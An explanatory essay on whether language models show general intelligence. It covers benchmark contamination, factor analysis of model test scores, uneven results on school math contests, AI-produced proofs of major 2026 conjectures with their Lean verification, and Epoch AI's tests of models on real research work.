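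Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to find them. He objected that steady improvement gave Marcus no reason to expect progress to stop below human level. If GPT-2 could answer 20% of all reasoning questions and GPT-3 could answer 40%, some later model might answer 100%. But he wasn't sure this kind of scaling could produce a model of the world, and put the chance close to even. He also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, and might beat a ten-year-old at such questions. When he asked a five-year-old some of Marcus's questions, she got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

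Marcus would probably have won his bet, since GPT-4 did much worse than people on some of Lewis and Mitchell's altered puzzles. Alexander's expectation has held up better over time, because today's leading models rarely fail short questions about everyday situations like the ones Marcus used. But developers achieved this by adding reward training, test-time computation and tools as well as scaling pretraining. The history therefore supports the prediction that the failures would go away more than it supports any one view of what would remove them.

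The argument also has a selection problem, because developers can read the skeptics' lists of failures and train on them. Fixed failures may then only show that developers can fix what critics point out. Published tests have the same weakness. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, reports strong signs that problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) had leaked into training data. Shojaee and colleagues also suspected this.

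Tests with new problems avoid most of this. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the new problems for 2026.

They also ask models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. When they introduced this test in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. In August they switched to a new set of false statements, and GPT-6 Astra didn't claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said in the other 91 that it couldn't prove it. Memorized answers can't explain this, so this improvement went beyond the examples critics had published. It is still limited to mathematics, and the trend in tested subjects is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody tests.

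### Whether scores rise together

Pinker compares the general factor in people's mental test scores to horsepower. Psychologists find this factor using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.

Suppose researchers give many models tests of logic, vocabulary and arithmetic, and find a correlation of 0.72 between logic and vocabulary, 0.63 between logic and arithmetic, and 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic. A single hidden factor can explain these correlations if logic scores depend on it with a strength of 0.9, vocabulary scores with 0.8 and arithmetic scores with 0.7. Each correlation is then the product of two strengths, for example 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for logic and vocabulary. The factor would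 account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in logic scores.

Three tests are too few to check the idea, since one factor can fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test, such as coding, makes a check possible. If coding correlates with logic at 0.54, coding's strength must be 0.6, and it should correlate with arithmetic at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the measured correlation with arithmetic is 0.8 instead, coding and arithmetic share something that the general factor leaves out.

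Studies of language models disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilic and colleagues found only one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think the main reason is that the two teams sampled different models (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, *Nature*, 2026). Psychologists rarely have this problem, because the adult population changes more slowly than the population of models, which changes every year.

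The research group Epoch AI goes further and summarizes a model's results on many tests as one number, its Capability Index. Dekoninck and colleagues use a similar method, in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d))).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and α (always positive) is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When α is 1, a model succeeds half the time if its ability equals the difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is two units higher.

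An index like this assumes a single ability, so it can't show that one exists. It also implies that the model with the higher θ should have the better chance on every question. Results from October 2026 don't fit that:

| Model | Finding answers to research questions | Responding to false statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |

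Gemini is much better than Kimi at finding answers and clearly worse at responding to false statements, and the same was true in August and September. A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7% in the last column, ahead of both. A defender of the single factor could reply that this column measures honesty more than ability. Tests of problem-solving alone agree closely. Across 28 models, scores on the research questions correlated at 0.95 with scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test written by human experts. But both are mathematics tests, so the correlation is little evidence about abilities in general.

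### A factor without an ability

Test scores can also correlate without a general ability behind them. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size goes up with vocabulary because both increase with age. Computing power could have the same effect in language models. Suppose each tenfold increase adds 20 points to a model's translation score and 15 to its chess score, through separate mechanisms. The two scores would correlate perfectly across models trained with different amounts of computing power. Training data could have a similar effect if companies that improve their data tend to do so in many subjects at once.

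Zhou and colleagues describe work in which Ruan and colleagues inferred hidden abilities from models' scores and found that these abilities rise linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Both explanations predict this. A better test would compare models trained with the same amount of computation on similar data. If the models that were better at translation were still better at chess, the amount of computation couldn't be the reason.

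Even then, the factor might not be a single ability. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) traces the debate about general intelligence to a dispute between the psychologists Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Thomson proposed that each test draws instead on a sample of many small, independent abilities. If every test uses a random 60% of them, any two tests will overlap enough to correlate at about 0.6, and factor analysis will find one general factor even though no general ability exists.

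This may not matter much for forecasting. If computing power drives the factor, more computing power should still raise scores on the kinds of test used in the analysis. But that gives little reason to expect progress on abilities those tests leave out.

Dhar and colleagues also present evidence that some scores don't rise together. They compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and on tests of more ordinary tasks such as coding and picking out names in a text. A model that did better on ARC didn't necessarily do better on the others.

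This is a good reason not to treat puzzle scores as a measure of usefulness. It is weaker evidence against a general factor, because correlations shrink when everyone in the sample is similar. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts little about performance among professionals, who are nearly all tall. People's votes also depend on an answer's style, not only on whether it is right.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring a model's generality rather than its intelligence. By generality they mean how well it does across a wide range of tasks and how its success falls as they get harder. If two models both average 80%, but one fails only the hardest fifth of tasks and the other fails a random fifth, including trivial ones, the first is far more predictable. Their formula gives a higher generality score for a smaller spread of success across levels of difficulty. Used alone, it can rate a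 weaker model as more general, because a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a smaller spread than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The formula therefore has to be used alongside a measure of ability.

### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues rate the questions instead of comparing models with each other. They had GPT-4o rate more than 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, attention and several kinds of knowledge. The levels start at 0 and are based on how large a group of people would be likely to include someone who can answer. At level 3, for example, a group of 10³ (1,000) people should have a better than 95% chance of including one.

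To measure a model's logical reasoning, they select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than logical reasoning, and find the level of that demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike a factor from factor analysis, the result doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

The ratings also help predict success on individual questions. Given one question that GPT-4o had answered correctly and one it had got wrong, a program using only six features of each question could identify which was which 86% of the time. On tests new to the program, the figure was 81%.

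Some of this predictive success comes from features largely unrelated to the skill being tested. A program given only how unusual a question was, how much work it took and how hard its answer was to guess also made fairly good predictions. Models may do better on familiar questions because they have seen similar ones in training, so a test labelled "reasoning" partly measures other things. Two such tests can therefore give different results even if the models' reasoning is the same in both.

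This approach largely answers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint, because a developer could predict that the next model will reach level 5 in logical reasoning and turn out to be wrong. But Zhou and colleagues chose the demands in advance, based on research on people, animals and AI, so the ratings can't establish whether the abilities are separate inside a model.

In the two model families where different sizes were compared, nearly all abilities improved less between the second-largest and largest models than between smaller ones. This may be a sign of diminishing returns, though in the Llama family the last step multiplied the number of parameters by only 4.5, compared with about 8 for the step before. None of the 15 models tested was newer than the first generation of reasoning models.

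### The school contests

GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but under 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders, a gap that a single ability doesn't easily explain. Tenenbaum sees such unevenness as a predictable result of scaling up systems that start with no built-in understanding of the world.

*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on problems from Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for schoolchildren, and compared them with more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18. Kimi-Thinking-2506, an open model, would have ranked above about 95% of the students at four of the higher levels, but above only 47% at the lowest. Pictures in the problems may explain much of this gap.

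Problems with pictures were easier for the students than problems without them, but harder for the models. The lower levels have more pictures, and solving those problems mostly requires seeing what the pictures show. At higher levels the text tends to describe the figure, so a model can often reason from the text alone. On problems without pictures, the models' accuracy tended to fall as the level rose, as one would expect. Torres-Camps and colleagues suggest that models and students may reason in fundamentally different ways, but poor vision would explain much of this pattern.

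The gap has since narrowed. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 97% on the 2026 AIME and 94.9% on the 2025 Kangaroo contest, with each problem shown as an image. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored only 72.3% on Kangaroo. The 94.9% is an average over six age groups, so the score for the youngest group could be lower, and the problems had been public for a year. Dekoninck and colleagues have since stopped testing models on the contest, and GPT-5.5 is the newest model they list a score for.

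Kangaroo is also much easier for people than the AIME, so a student who scored 97% on the AIME should make hardly any mistakes on it. The models' mistakes were often on problems that require working with the image itself. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that models trained mainly on text first describe a picture in words, even when a person would solve the problem just by looking at it.

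## Open research problems and real work

The Kangaroo contest has published answers, so a model's training data may include them. No model can have memorized the answer to a research problem that nobody had solved, but its training data may have included most of the ideas in the solution, and people may have guided the model to that solution.

### From unit distances to matrix multiplication

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond until one diagonal is one unit long gives five. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first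 somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts the result as an autonomous contribution to research.

In early August, AI's greatest mathematical successes were still answers to Erdős's problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Then in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and on 6 October it released 372 results from most areas of mathematics.

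On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent of a grid of numbers. For the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The determinant adds up the same products but gives some of them a minus sign, so here it is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. Circuits that only add and multiply can calculate the determinant of an n × n grid with a number of gates polynomial in n. The proofs show that no such circuits exist for the permanent.

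Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the exact bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of gates is at least n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3), where c is some positive constant. This power eventually exceeds any fixed number but grows very slowly. If c were 1, the power would be 2 for a grid with about 3,000 rows and 3 for one with about 500 billion. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. The best known circuits use about 2ⁿ gates, far more than either lower bound.

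The next day, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n × n grids by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes about n^2.25. For grids with 10,000 rows, that is about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method, ignoring constant factors. The November proof shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

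Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in this, and that he never expected proving an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. A model that only repeated expert opinion would have answered 2, which is wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The function encodes the prime numbers, and the hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from its expected value. The result was November's most famous, and the method behind it is fairly well documented.

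Their argument derives from a method that Stepanov used to prove an easier version of the hypothesis, about curves over finite number systems. The goal there is to prove an upper bound on the number of points a curve can have. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, and a zero counts ten times if the polynomial vanishes there to order ten, as x¹⁰ does at 0. So if a mathematician can construct a polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes to order ten at every point she wants to count, there are at most 100 such points.

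Vanishing to order ten has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate this vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetrical function belonging to one group of transformations into a function belonging to another group. The proof has to limit the size of a sum over primes. The chain's length grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the sum's length, so a sum 100 times longer needs a chain about ten times longer.

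Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old. The new idea was to use one in place of the other. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Claude's suggestion looks like a new connection.

Alpöge guided much of the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude's crucial suggestion came late in the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes Quanta Magazine's comparison of this repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are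 therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone. But Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the proof, so he can't have dictated it to Claude.

He published it as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against fixed logical rules, so nobody has to read the code to know that the steps are valid. But the code might prove a subtly different statement, or a bug in the kernel might let a false step through.

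The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) deals with both. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in the code exactly matches the Lean standard library's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They then ran several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, and all accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result one day after Alpöge released it.

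Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a shorter version that also passed the checks. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

Lean confirms that the hypothesis is true but doesn't give an explanation people can follow. Rubinstein is using several AI models to help write a guide for mathematicians. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

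### How often models succeed

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a year was four. People working with AI, as Alpöge did, share the credit for some of these.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, at 78 of 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). This matters because a counterexample can be easier to find than a proof. To disprove a claim about all whole numbers, a program may only have to try candidates until one fails, whereas a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

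OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to produce those 372 results, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI lists 63% of the results as full solutions, and counting only those lowers the rate to about 6%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead tests models on a fixed set of problems. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without help and with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

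Having to write everything in Lean makes this test harder than ordinary research. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A success rate of a few percent is remarkable on problems that specialists had failed to solve, but someone who needs a particular problem solved still can't count on a model to do it.

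### Old methods and new ones

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized his own technique in the October release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. He and Sabine Braun had used this technique in a paper on curvature. OpenAI's model used it in solutions to two problems that, in his words, "could not be farther apart".

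This is skilled reuse of a published idea, and Sauer calls the solutions deeply creative. He also says that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. A definition of original research that excludes reusing a method in an unexpected place would also exclude much human mathematics.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also from October, seems to contain a newer idea. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof relies on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In her first reactions, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the code a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, different from both codes she knew from earlier work.

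The model apparently had to invent this object and then reason about it at length, which is hard to reconcile with the threshold view's prediction that such systems would have no new ideas. However, people had posed the question and decided that it was worth answering.

### Knowledge and checking

In its *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize accepts that reasoning models can do impressive work but argues that they reason well only where they have broad knowledge of the subject and a program can check their answers. Human reasoning, it argues, doesn't have these limits. Williams similarly suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

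Mathematics fits the claim very well. Models are trained on an enormous mathematical literature, and one number theorist told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematics is also a verifiable domain, meaning that a program can check answers.

Automatic checking can help in two ways. During training, developers can use it to reward right answers. After release, people can use it to discard a model's failures quickly, so even a model that solves only 9% of its problems might be useful. Similarly, a consultant who wrote nine useless reports for every good one would soon lose clients, but might be worth hiring if there were a quick way to find the good one.

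The model doesn't seem to need a complete formal check of each proof, though. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a full Lean certificate. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 proofs and repaired 14. This low failure rate over the first four days suggests that the model can often write a sound proof in prose, but it may have learned to do so from problems that a program could check.

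Writing for other mathematicians is harder to check automatically, and the same release did much worse at it. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why the methods applied despite known results about their limits, and many of its citations were irrelevant. The model had the same knowledge of the subject for both the proof and the explanation, so a lack of knowledge doesn't easily account for the difference, though many brilliant mathematicians also write badly.

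The other half of ARC Prize's claim, about people, is easy to overstate. Proving a theorem in number theory takes years of study, and mathematicians rely on colleagues to find their mistakes. But people also cope with many situations in which they have neither training nor anyone to correct them, such as calming a quarrel between strangers. The claim is more convincing if the difference between people and models is one of degree.

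### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tested six recent models on less checkable work, using tasks from its own research and operations. Staff graded the work by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

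On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data center at the level of a contractor.

These habits matter less in mathematics. A weak first attempt does little harm when a checker rejects it and the model can try again. In a research report, the model itself has to detect that its first idea is poor, and a model that rates its own work above better alternatives won't do this reliably. This could explain ARC Prize's claim, but the study doesn't isolate the effect. The models may also have lacked information that Epoch's staff never wrote down, such as what their colleagues consider an interesting finding.

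A model can average 82% without passing a single task, because a report with good data, sound methods and clear charts is still unusable if it misses the main point. The pass rate matters more to employers, who care about whether they have to redo the work. Researchers who want to know whether a model can reason may learn more from the partial scores.

Some of the earlier tests help to separate knowledge from checking, because they had one without the other:

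| Work | Has much been written about it? | Can a program check it? | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research mathematics | Yes | Yes | Proofs of famous conjectures |
| Esoteric programming languages | Little | Yes | 11.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Not about the individual games | Yes | 100% with OpenAI's adapter |
| Epoch AI's tasks | Much of the background | Mostly not | No task at staff standard |

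The programming results suggest that checking isn't enough when a model has little relevant knowledge, since GPT-5.4 did badly even though it could see the results of its failed programs. GPT-6.2 Astra's success at the games suggests that checking can be enough, but the games need only core knowledge, which models can pick up from text. GPT-6.2 Astra is also much newer than GPT-5.4 and might do better at the programming tasks.

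Epoch's tasks are the only ones in the table without reliable automatic checking, so the table can't show that checking explains the difference in performance. A cleaner experiment would take one kind of work, such as analysing a dataset, and compare how well a model does on questions with a checkable answer and on questions that need an expert's judgment. If the model did equally well on both, that would be evidence against ARC Prize's claim.

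### Judging intelligence from behaviour

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that general intelligence is the best explanation of what language models can do. People can't look inside a colleague's mind, so they judge whether she is intelligent from what she says and does. The four researchers argued that people should judge machines the same way.

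This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well the alternatives explain the same evidence. One alternative is that models remember answers. The results of May to November, which came after the essay, make that much less plausible, because there were no existing proofs of the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP to remember. Another is that models have a large collection of skills that are powerful in some fields and unreliable in others. Epoch's results fit that explanation at least as well as they fit general intelligence.

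A published reply to Chen and colleagues objects that people and models aren't comparable black boxes, because they came to behave as they do by different routes. The same behaviour can therefore be strong evidence about a person but weak evidence about a model. Suppose a student with real understanding would pass a hard exam 80% of the time, and one relying on memory would pass only 1% of the time. A pass then favours understanding by 80 to 1. A model that has read thousands of similar exams might pass from memory 40% of the time, so its pass would favour understanding by only 2 to 1.

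Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. We know from experience that someone who can prove a hard theorem can nearly always follow a simple story or see that a picture shows three cats. That pattern doesn't hold for models, as their uneven results on school contests showed.

Behaviour is still evidence despite this objection. Otherwise, nothing a machine achieved could ever count in its favour, however new or varied the problems were. Researchers can also study models more easily than brains, because they can copy models and switch parts off, although they can't yet trace how a model finds a long proof.

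Chen and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger when it rests on new tasks, where remembered answers can't help, than when a model resembles a person only on familiar tests. It would be much stronger if a model met Epoch's staff standard on work unlike anything its developers had trained it to do.
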